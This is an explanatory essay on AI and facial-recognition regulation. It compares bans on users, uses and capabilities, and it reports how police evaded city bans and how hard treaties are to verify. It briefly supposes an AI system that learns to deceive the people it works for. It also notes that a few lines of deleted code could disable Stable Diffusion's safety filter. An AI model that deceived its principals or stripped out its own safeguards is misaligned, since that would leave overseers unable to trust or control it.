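# Banning particular users of an AI capability versus restricting the capability itself

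## What is the difference between banning a user, banning a use and restricting a capability?

A user ban forbids a named class of people or bodies, such as a city's police, from using a technology that others may still use. A use ban forbids a purpose or an act, whoever does it and whatever tool they use. The law against murder, for example, applies regardless of the weapon. A capability restriction limits building, holding or distributing the technology itself, whatever its maker or owner intends to do with it. Governments have tried all three kinds of rule on technologies they feared, including facial recognition, spyware and experiments on dangerous pathogens. Lawmakers are now debating which to apply to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

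These rules differ in who may still use the capability and in what inspectors have to look for. A city that bans its own police from using face search software has only one department to monitor, while a country that bans the software itself has to find anyone building or selling it, possibly abroad.

### A face search engine, stage by stage

Facial recognition shows the difference well, because lawmakers have intervened at every stage of its development and use. Roughly, the software collects photographs and turns each face into a string of numbers, called a faceprint, so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers. To identify a stranger, someone uploads a picture, and the software returns the stored faces with the most similar numbers, which are likely matches but can be wrong.

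Clearview AI, an American company, built the best-known engine of this kind by copying billions of pictures from Facebook and other sites. The company told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches on it by 2023, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, repeats that figure.

The first step is building a face database, and Illinois regulated this early. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. The European Union went further in the AI Act, its general law on AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act has since February 2025 forbidden anyone to market or use an AI system that builds or enlarges a face database by untargeted scraping, which means copying faces in bulk from websites or security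 cameras without targeting particular people. The ban applies to those who supply the system and those who use it, including the police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists several things the ban doesn't cover, including scraping aimed at particular people and scraping done without AI.

Different rules apply to keeping a database once it has been built. The same 2008 Illinois act requires a private company to publish a schedule for destroying its faceprints, and to destroy them once the original purpose has been met or within three years of its last dealing with the person, whichever comes first. The European ban is weaker here. By the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, it does not seem to stop police from searching a database that someone scraped before the ban began. Older data-protection law partly fills this gap. For example, Italy's privacy regulator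 fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to erase the data it held on people in Italy.

A rule on selling binds the supplier and limits which customers it can serve. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, sued Clearview under the Illinois act, and the ACLU records that a judge signed the agreed order on May 11, 2022. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, the order permanently bars Clearview from offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. It also bars the company for five years from selling access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police. The order binds only Clearview, so a rival with the same software would have to lose its own lawsuit before similar limits applied to it.

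Giving access is a separate stage from selling, because a supplier can let a customer run searches without handing over a copy of the database. Under access control, the supplier keeps the capability in its own hands and lets only approved customers use it for approved purposes, either by choice or because a court or statute requires it. Clearview's settlement contains a crude version of this. JURIST's *Clearview AI settles lawsuit over facial recognition privacy* (2022) reported that the company may still give access to government employees acting in their official capacity. An access rule stops working once a customer has its own copy, so it matters a great deal whether software runs on the supplier's machines or the buyer's.

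The last and most familiar rules govern use of the engine. San Francisco was the first American city to forbid its own departments to use facial recognition. MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out at the time that private companies there could still use it. A rule in Portland, Oregon, instead forbids private entities to use the technology in places of public accommodation, meaning shops, restaurants and other premises open to the public. In Europe, the AI Act forbids police to scan faces live in public spaces, with narrowly defined exceptions. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that this ban, unlike the others in the same article, covers only use. Companies may therefore still sell such systems, which the police would presumably need in order to rely on their exceptions.

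### Why real laws mix the kinds

San Francisco's ordinance is close to a pure user ban, but most laws mix the categories. Portland's rule specifies both the users and a place. The European rule on live scanning specifies the police, a purpose, a type of tool and a setting, so it is part user ban and part use ban. The Illinois act restricts a capability, the collecting and keeping of faceprints, but it binds only private bodies. It is nearly the reverse of San Francisco's ordinance, so a resident who wanted protection from both shops and police would need both laws.

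An export control is a capability restriction because it applies to a particular product, but it resembles a user ban because buyers in some countries may receive the product and buyers in others may not. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips since late 2022.

Rules tend to be blunter the further they act from the final user, which Curl and Rozenshtein treat as a general principle. A limit on chips holds back medical research along with weapons work, because a chip maker cannot tell which its customer will do. A rule on the final user can target the harmful act alone, but someone has to detect and judge that act. Separating harmful uses from legitimate ones is hardest for dual-use technologies, which serve both. The same ability that lets an AI write a phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving up a password, also lets it write an advertisement. A few harms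 avoid this problem. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful in any setting, so a rule against producing them requires little knowledge of context.

### Whether a rule can be enforced, and whether it lasts

Enforceability is how well an authority can detect breaches, identify who is responsible, and punish or stop them. Durability is how long a rule stays in force and keeps its effect, despite repeal attempts, waivers, narrow readings and technical change. A ban may stay in law for decades without anyone checking compliance, and a strictly enforced rule may end after the next election.

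Curl and Rozenshtein say lawmakers should ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences will deter violations. The answers vary considerably by stage. Customs officers can see whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, but it is far harder to learn whether a company's internal safety practice matches its public promises. Curl and Rozenshtein cite criminology research showing that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the penalty, so money spent on detection may do more than a higher maximum fine. They also warn that an unenforceable rule can be worse than none, because law-abiding firms bear the cost of complying while the public believes that somebody is in control.

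To judge whether a rule can be enforced, an outsider can look at the breaches that auditors, courts or journalists have uncovered, the sanctions that someone has actually suffered, and the volume of use before and after the rule. A record with no breaches may mean that everybody complies or that nobody is looking. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, French and Dutch regulators fined Clearview €20 million, €20 million and €30 million. The fines show that the regulators could detect a breach and identify who was responsible, but not whether the company changed what it did. The volume of use is the best evidence but usually the hardest to get. Clearview's million searches is a single national total that doesn't separate places with a ban from places without one. Even a fall in the count would need checking for circumvention, which means getting the forbidden result by a route that the rule does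 not cover or its enforcers do not see.

Repeals, waivers, expiry dates and exceptions that legislators add later are signs of how durable a rule is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The American chip controls have formally lasted longer, but by December 2025 the government had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell one of its advanced chips to China. Clearview's Illinois sales ban had an expiry date from the start.

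### Regulating the use, the model or the developer

In AI policy, the choice among these rules has become a dispute about what the law should regulate. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, wants the law to regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Perault (2025) set out the firm's case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. If someone injures a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell factories how to make hammers. Legislators also put no duties on the designers of the protocols that carry web pages and email, though people who used them for fraud were held liable. Perault argues that rules on how to build an AI model fall hardest on startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as large companies can, and do not change whether a fraudster is liable. He would rather train prosecutors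 to bring cases under existing laws.

The ease of copying software strengthens this argument. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that people can be denied access to computing chips, which are limited in number, while data and algorithms are easily shared. A national rule against publishing a program may only move the publishing abroad. According to the notes to Andreessen Horowitz's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a conversation with the firm's Martin Casado, uncertainty about regulation is already discouraging open releases of AI models in the United States and pushing new developers towards Chinese ones. The firm has an obvious interest in the matter, though that does not make the point wrong.

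Another objection to restricting a capability comes from the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts have held that computer source code is speech. One essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that laws aimed at large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for laws that restrict speech. Another Lawfare essay describes a warning from civil-society groups and academics that export controls on a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, could raise the same problem. Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. Rules on use can also run into the First Amendment. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they threatened satire and parody.

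Those who want rules that apply before an AI system reaches its users reply that punishing use comes too late for the worst harms. Punishing use works for hammers because an attacker with a hammer hurts few people and the police can usually find them. Some AI harms would be fast or irreversible, and the person responsible might be anonymous or in another country. A few might involve no human wrongdoer. If an AI system learns during training to deceive the people it works for, its user cannot see the fault and may be its first victim, so it would not make sense to aim the rule at users.

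A different complaint is that rules on use spread over the whole economy. Samuel Hammond, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, has argued that they often end up broader than rules on the technology, citing the EU's AI Act. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, supports his argument. It would have required firms to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. Read literally, it might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to give the state an assessment of the site's algorithm.

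Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, answered Hammond in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball distinguishes sector-by-sector rules on the use of AI from rules on conduct, which apply regardless of the technology. Europe's ban on AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools is a rule on use, and Ball finds it absurd because a teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood from the pupil's face. He prefers rules on conduct, which this section's opening definition calls use bans. A commenter under the essay, apparently Hammond, agreed that they are better but called them beside the point because they do not help a government monitor the few companies building the most advanced systems.

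Ball returned to that problem a year later with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposes that the law target particular companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten firms in the United States building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A threshold that high also addresses much of Perault's worry about startups.

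Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base regulation on the company rather than the model for several reasons. Compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, miss small models that perform well because they spend longer working on each question. A trigger based on dangerous properties would be worse, since a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Some risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, do not come from the model. They compare developers to banks, where a lapse in procedures can make a sound product dangerous overnight, unlike a drug that has already left the factory. Their proposal resembles a user rule because it depends on who someone is, but it applies when models are being built and forbids nothing by itself. The duties it triggers could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that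 nuclear plants undergo.

Congress has been moving towards oversight of developers but has not settled on an approach. In one week of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By August the two had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency in model development, oversight and incident reporting, according to a Fortune (2026) opinion piece by a group that campaigns for such laws.

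Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own scheme. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They think regulators could handle this, since banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and a maker of frontier models would find it hard to hide. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous abilities could spread to cheaper models from smaller developers, which a rule for the largest firms would miss. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between states. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but admit they have no very good answer on how to regulate the models themselves.

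## What decides whether a ban can be enforced and how long it lasts?

A rule against misusing a technology can act at several points, from when someone acquires it to when a court punishes them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this sequence the Misuse Chain. First, someone acquires the capabilities they need and carries out the misuse. The misuse then harms people by some route, which others may be able to block. Finally, the authorities, the victims or the companies involved respond.

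A ban on fake sexual images of a real person can be enforced at several stages. The company behind an image generator can remove sexual pictures from its training data or refuse certain requests, a social media platform can find the images and take them down before many people see them, and a prosecutor can charge whoever made them. The easiest stage to block may have nothing to do with AI. For example, someone with a computer-generated list of new toxins still has to make and spread one, and the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals rather than information about them.

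Capability restrictions and user bans both act at the first stage, while a use ban relies mainly on punishment at the last stage. Anderljung and Hazell's broader term, "capabilities interventions", covers content filters and customer checks as well as limits on building a model.

Like Curl and Rozenshtein, Anderljung and Hazell find early measures blunter and generally prefer to act late. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they accept early measures most readily when the harm is severe, later measures are not enough, and there is a way to target the misuse. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Defence against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to limit who gets them. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), keeps these conditions and adds the example of screening orders for synthetic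 DNA.

### Weighing misuse against use

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a formula for it:

(misuses ÷ uses × average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate × average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The first bracket, the Value Ratio, is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of use. The second, the Targetedness Ratio, measures how well the intervention picks out misuse. It divides the true-positive rate (the share of misuses caught) by the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate uses caught by mistake). The product is the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost, so a score above 1 favours the intervention. At one point the 2023 paper defines the Targetedness Ratio in words with lost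 use on top. The equation must be the intended version, since Anderljung and Hazell treat better targeting as a reason to intervene.

In this invented example, there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a typical legitimate use does good, so the Value Ratio is 0.1. The table compares a filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses with a ban that blocks everything. The unit is the value of one typical legitimate use.

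| Harm of one misuse | Measure | Harm prevented | Value lost | Score | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Filter | 800 | 200 | 4 | 600 |
| 1,000 | Blanket ban | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | −9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Filter | 800,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 799,800 |
| 1,000,000 | Blanket ban | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 990,000 |

At the lower level of harm, the filter is clearly worth having and the ban is a bad idea. At the higher level, the ban scores 100, far below the filter, but it is the better choice because the 20% of misuses that get through the filter do more damage than the ban does. A score above 1 means only that a measure is better than doing nothing. In this example, the ban becomes the better choice once a misuse is about 49,000 times as harmful as a use is valuable.

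Real filters may perform much worse than the invented one. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. Detecting AI text differs from detecting misuse, but a filter with those rates would score only 0.29 in the first example. It would also wrongly flag people such as toxicologists working on antidotes, whose questions look like a poisoner's, so the lost uses may be worth more than the average.

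The formula takes the detection rate as an input, so it cannot predict whether people will obey. Suppose 99% of would-be misusers evade the blanket ban while all legitimate users comply. The true-positive rate drops to 1%, the false-positive rate stays at 100%, and the ban's score at the higher level of harm falls from 100 to 1, no better than having no rule. Five questions help predict how widely people will evade a rule: how many parties must comply, whether breaches are visible, whether substitutes exist, whether the enforcer must also follow the rule, and whether anyone can undo a failure.

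### How many parties must comply

Suppose a city forbids its police to use face search software, but 50 neighbouring agencies may still use it. If each neighbour independently has a 5% chance of running a search for the city's officers, the chance that at least one does so is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). If the rule instead binds the suppliers, and there are only two, each with a 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. To get the 50 agencies down to 10%, the chance for each would have to be about 0.2%.

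This calculation assumes that neighbouring agencies decide independently, but they may follow the same state guidance. If all 50 did what one state office told them, the chance of getting help would fall to 5%. But officers can improve their chances by calling the agency they expect to agree and by asking again later.

A 10% chance that a supplier lets the software or the underlying model leak can be worse than a 92% chance that a neighbour helps with a search. The neighbour runs one search and can refuse the next request, but a leak may put the software or model permanently within everyone's reach.

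Legal scholars have long studied how a few parties can prevent misconduct by many others. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented, as with accountants whose clients commit fraud. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American law letting credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to spend money on preventing fraud.

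Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review limits on weapons from ancient times to the present and conclude that arms control agreements are also more feasible when they need fewer states. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several treaties despite being enemies, partly because together they held so much of the world's military power. With AI, the number of parties may grow after a rule takes effect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes barriers to entry that are high at the frontier but falling for copying what already exists. Toner's main objection to trying to contain a capability indefinitely, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that the cost of any given capability falls over time.

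### Whether breaches show

Rules on AI often don't specify who should look for breaches. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted 127 prohibitions, some of them only guidance, in places with no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Of these, 90 addressed a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. For 56% of the prohibitions, the text didn't indicate who would notice a breach. Of the rest, more than half left the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight, named an outside monitor. The count covers only what the texts specify, so it may understate enforcement in practice. Police investigate crimes, for example, even though criminal laws rarely name a monitor.

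Schwab and colleagues point out that an evaluator can test for a capability before release, while a forbidden use can be seen only after it happens. Lawmakers have made little use of this advantage. About half of the prohibitions on use were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability, and none of the 127 specified the capability level that would trigger it.

A vague limit is also hard to enforce. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple limits, such as the ban on blinding lasers, last longer because each side knows what it has agreed to and can recognise a violation. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict how they used submarines and aerial bombing without giving up either. They held back at first when war came, but the limits proved impractical in combat and soon collapsed.

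### When inspection gives away too much

Even when a ban draws a clear line, checking compliance may carry unacceptable risks. In arms control, inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also see its weaknesses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the success and failure of arms agreements by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wider use means that inspectors learn more about things the agreement doesn't cover.

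Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods because their properties changed. Four cases show how the two properties combine.

| Technology | Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Treaties, with little difficulty over dual use |
| Nuclear technology | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
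| Warships | Easy to tell apart | Wide | Treaties that each state checked with its own intelligence |
| Space weapons from 1970 | Hard to tell apart | Wide | Repeated talks and no agreement |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for their space programme and their military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the late 1960s, military missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell the two apart, so they stopped demanding inspections and signed limits in the 1970s. Satellites, meanwhile, became harder to classify, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between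 1978 and 1989. According to a 1984 Reagan administration report, the inspections needed to check a ban could reveal an unacceptable amount about other American systems.

Better spy satellites could also explain the missile treaties. Vaynman and Volpe answer with a declassified American intelligence estimate from 1971, which attributed the new confidence to physical differences between the rockets. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, though probably few governments wanted one. Their study also mostly explains whether states reached an agreement, not whether they kept it. For example, states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspection system.

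Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and therefore almost impossible to limit by treaty. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, since observers can see the effects of an action without examining the technology behind it. But states could then respond only after the damage is done. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts their pessimism about AI in general, but not about a narrow limit on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. States could reduce what inspectors learn by, for instance, keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI.

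Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more cautious about monitoring computers. A large training cluster is a visible industrial site that draws a lot of power, which helps monitoring, but the same machines may serve commercial products and intelligence agencies. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, so states might share less. Daley cites the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed intrusive inspection.

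Espionage matters less inside one country, but the same problem appears in milder forms. A company may refuse an auditor to protect trade secrets, and a police force may refuse one to protect its investigations.

### What people can use instead

A ban achieves little if the people it targets can get the same result elsewhere. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customers could move to providers in less regulated countries, and that the requirement did not apply to people running their own machines.

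Substitutes also affect which link in the Misuse Chain to restrict. In 2021 two researchers reversed the settings of a drug discovery program so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. They had built the program from public data and software, so a rule against sharing it would not have stopped a competent chemist for long. Ingredients and laboratory services are harder to replace. Anderljung and Hazell still see some value in restricting access to such programs, because fewer people could then cause harm, but they think controls outside AI probably matter more.

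Lawful substitutes, by contrast, make a ban easier to accept. According to Scharre and Lamberth, most successful weapons bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, and military value is the most important factor in whether states want to limit a weapon. States gave up almost nothing when they agreed not to use weapons that leave fragments invisible to X-rays, since ordinary bullets disable a soldier just as well. Similarly, a police force with other ways to identify a suspect has less reason to evade a ban on face searches or lobby for its repeal.

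### When the rule binds its enforcer

Laws that restrict the police are difficult to enforce because the police normally investigate when somebody breaks the law. Governments face the same difficulty whenever they restrict themselves. Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil's courts and Japan's public bodies must report AI incidents to another part of the same state, so nobody outside the government can hold it to account. Of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious AI incidents, 19 stated no consequence for failing to report.

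No higher authority polices the states that sign arms agreements. According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind restrains armies in wartime much more than international disapproval does. A city police department has no such rival, so the pressure has to come from someone outside it, such as a court, an independent auditor or a newspaper, who needs access to records that the department controls. The ACLU could take Clearview to court in part because Illinois law lets private individuals sue companies over their faceprints. A rule is much weaker if only the mayor's office can enforce it against the mayor's own police.

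### Whether a failure can be undone

A company that finds an approved customer misusing its model can close the account. A court can order a police department to stop running searches, though it cannot undo past arrests. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall it, even if it turns out to be dangerous, and people may be able to remove its safeguards. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

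This changes how early enforcers must find a breach. Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model, they have found out too late to prevent it. For harms of this sort, a fine two years later can only deter the next offender.

The risk of a leak grows with time, just as it grows with the number of parties. If a supplier has a 5% chance of a leak each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 40%. A rule meant to keep dangerous software secret must succeed every year, whereas a city can recover from a year of poor enforcement. The yearly risk can also rise. Scharre and Lamberth observe that some arms agreements work only until technology or politics changes. According to Vaynman and Volpe, observers could easily tell military drones from civilian ones until about 2006. Many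 now look the same, and cheap commercial models have spread through both armies and civilian industry.

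## Did city bans on police use of facial recognition hold?

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition has been in force since July 2019, and a police spokesman has conceded that officers broke it at least five times. The city imposed no penalty. Other bans have a similar record. In the breaches that reporters have uncovered, officers usually got somebody else to run the search instead of buying the software. Several places have also loosened their rules.

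### What San Francisco's ban covers

The original text, an amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information it produces. So a department may not keep a system it already has, log in to someone else's, or act on a match that another agency has found. The text defines the technology to include any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify a person, or verify who they are, from their face.

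The main exception covers matches that a department receives without requesting them, provided that it logs their receipt in its annual surveillance report. Some exception like this is hard to avoid, since a police force cannot control what its neighbours send, but it means that the legality of a search can depend on whether anyone asked for it. The 2019 definitions also exempt the district attorney and the sheriff during investigations if they certify in writing that they need a specific technology. The certificate is a public record.

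San Francisco had to revise its ban within months because the definition, read literally, covered the feature that unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it. In December 2019 the Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to let departments own products with built-in face recognition if they need the products for something else, cannot delete the feature and do not use it. Departments must justify each purchase in writing beforehand and certify their compliance every year.

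The revision also limited the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, the ban would not cover an officer's own phone or a neighbouring force's software. The exception for unsolicited matches counts against that reading, because it would have little purpose if every match from outside were already lawful. The police have not relied on the literal reading either. Their spokesman accepted that asking other agencies for searches broke the ordinance, though a less cooperative department might argue otherwise.

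### Exceptions in other cities

Many bans have wider exceptions. In early 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans. Officials in six cities said police could still get information from facial recognition.

| City | What police could still use, according to officials |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Software that other police departments produce or share |
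| Boston | Facial recognition through other agencies |
| Alameda, California | Help from the FBI, for example during a crime spree |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Facial recognition that businesses provide |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Evidence from other police agencies, but not from businesses |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Information from other agencies and from businesses |

Pittsburgh's council knew about the exception in its 2020 ordinance when it voted. Council member Ricky Burgess supported the ordinance under protest and told his colleagues that it would not stop facial recognition. He said the city was already using the technology through the state and called the bill "window dressing". The Pittsburgh police say they do not use it.

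Northampton's ban, by contrast, may not let police use matches from outside the department, though the police chief believed it did. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, replied that the law forbids the department to spend any resources on facial recognition, including officers' time, and makes no exceptions. If he is right, the department misread the ban in its own favour and nobody had corrected it.

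The count of six cities out of 17 is probably too low. The Markup relied largely on what officials were willing to say, and its six cities don't include San Francisco or Austin, Texas, where police have also obtained facial recognition searches from outside.

There is no agreed total of bans because the published tallies count different things. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*, a think tank piece from 2020, counted San Francisco and thirteen other cities that had banned government use, plus Portland, Oregon, which had just banned commercial use as well. The Markup's figure of 17 is the number of bans it examined. The most quoted figure, 21 cities or counties plus the state of Vermont, comes from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, and covers places that voted to prohibit use by law enforcement. Because it counts votes, it need not fall when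 a city later weakens its ban, and it leaves out police departments that gave up the technology by internal policy.

### Asking the force next door

The simplest way for police to get around a ban is to ask another force to run the search. Washington Post reporter MacMillan (2024) documented this in Austin and San Francisco using emails and other police records.

A June 2020 resolution by Austin's council prohibits city employees from using facial recognition themselves or using "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger with the city manager's approval. Austin police then discovered that the force in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, had a subscription to Clearview. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander. They had explicitly asked for a search by email in at least six cases, and Leander sent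 results without a clear request in at least seven others. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, a trade news summary, overstates the evidence by describing all 13 as requests.

One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended the officer. The earlier example of 50 neighbouring agencies concerned the odds of finding a willing one, which no longer mattered once one had agreed and word had spread.

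Clearview's own rules did not stop this. The company forbids police customers from sharing access with anyone outside their agency, but its software made search results easy to export. In 2023 its chief executive told customers the company would restrict the export feature, partly because untrained recipients might make more mistakes. The Leander officer still appears to have pasted results into emails after that.

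An Austin police spokeswoman said neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches, and she promised a review. The city council said it had not known about them, according to a local report that Biometric Update cites.

In San Francisco, two officers asked a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, to identify suspects in a robbery, an assault and a stabbing in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing. The police department reported five such cases to the city's board of supervisors, and none produced a match. The department's internal investigators examined all five, but a spokesman would not say whether anyone was disciplined, calling that a personnel matter.

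Officers may also get a face search without explicitly asking for one. In 2020 San Francisco police sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the region's fusion centre, ran the picture through its own software and sent back a name. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the city's ban did not apply to the centre and that it runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. The police said that they had not asked for a face search, that several officers had recognised the man before the match arrived, and that in future they could not use any identification made by facial recognition.

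Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's district attorney, believes the case was not isolated. He says that officers commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other agencies, which could be expected to search for the face, and that the officers could then deny having asked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". No published count shows how common the practice was. If Boudin is right, the five reported cases include only direct requests. The rule could cover fliers by treating any photo sent to an agency known to run face searches as a request for one, unless the flier says not to run a search.

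### Other departments and private cameras

Police sometimes get around a limit with help from another department in the same city. New York has no ban, but since 2020 the police department's policy has generally limited its face searches to arrest photos and similar official pictures. In 2025 The City, a local news site, reported that a police detective had got around this limit through a fire marshal with access to Clearview. The marshal used it to identify a student accused of throwing an object at a protest in 2024. A judge dismissed the case. The police department's policy did not bind the fire department, although both answer to the same mayor. A city council ban can avoid this gap by covering every department, as San Francisco's does.

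New Orleans had a more serious breach, because the searches were automatic and covered anyone who walked past a camera. The council banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to request searches for suspects in violent crimes, with reports to the council. From early 2023, Project NOLA, a nonprofit that runs a private network of security cameras, used face recognition on more than 200 of them to look for people on a wanted list. Officers with the group's app received an alert with a location whenever a camera detected someone on the list (The Marshall Project, 2025). Police leaders suspended the arrangement shortly before the Washington Post exposed it in 2025.

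The police did not own the cameras or the software. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, argued that using a private group removes the safeguards that apply to police and prosecutors, which leaves the defence unable to hold anyone to account. The 2022 rules were written for searches in which a detective starts with one suspect and one photo. Project NOLA scanned continuously, and nobody had to file a request that the council could count.

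Portland's ban is the best-known attempt to regulate private operators too. It covers private use in premises open to the public. This also cuts off a source of tips to the police, since a store that identifies a shoplifter may pass on the name. The Markup reported that chains including Home Depot and Walmart had used or tested the technology in their stores by 2021. Business groups fought the proposal, and Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before. The Portland Business Alliance wanted exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, and the Oregon Bankers Association wanted banks to be able to give police evidence about robberies. The council refused these exceptions but kept one for anyone who must use the technology to comply with another law, such as border officers at the airport. The private ban does not cover a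 nonprofit that films a public street, so it might not have stopped Project NOLA.

### Searches that leave no trace in court

These breaches are hard to find because police rarely disclose a face search. They treat the result as a lead, not as proof of guilt, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. The Markup gives two examples from Florida. When Miami police identified protesters by face search, their reports mentioned only "investigative means", and defence lawyers learned of the searches from a television station. In Jacksonville, a police report on a $50 cocaine sale omitted the face search that had identified the seller.

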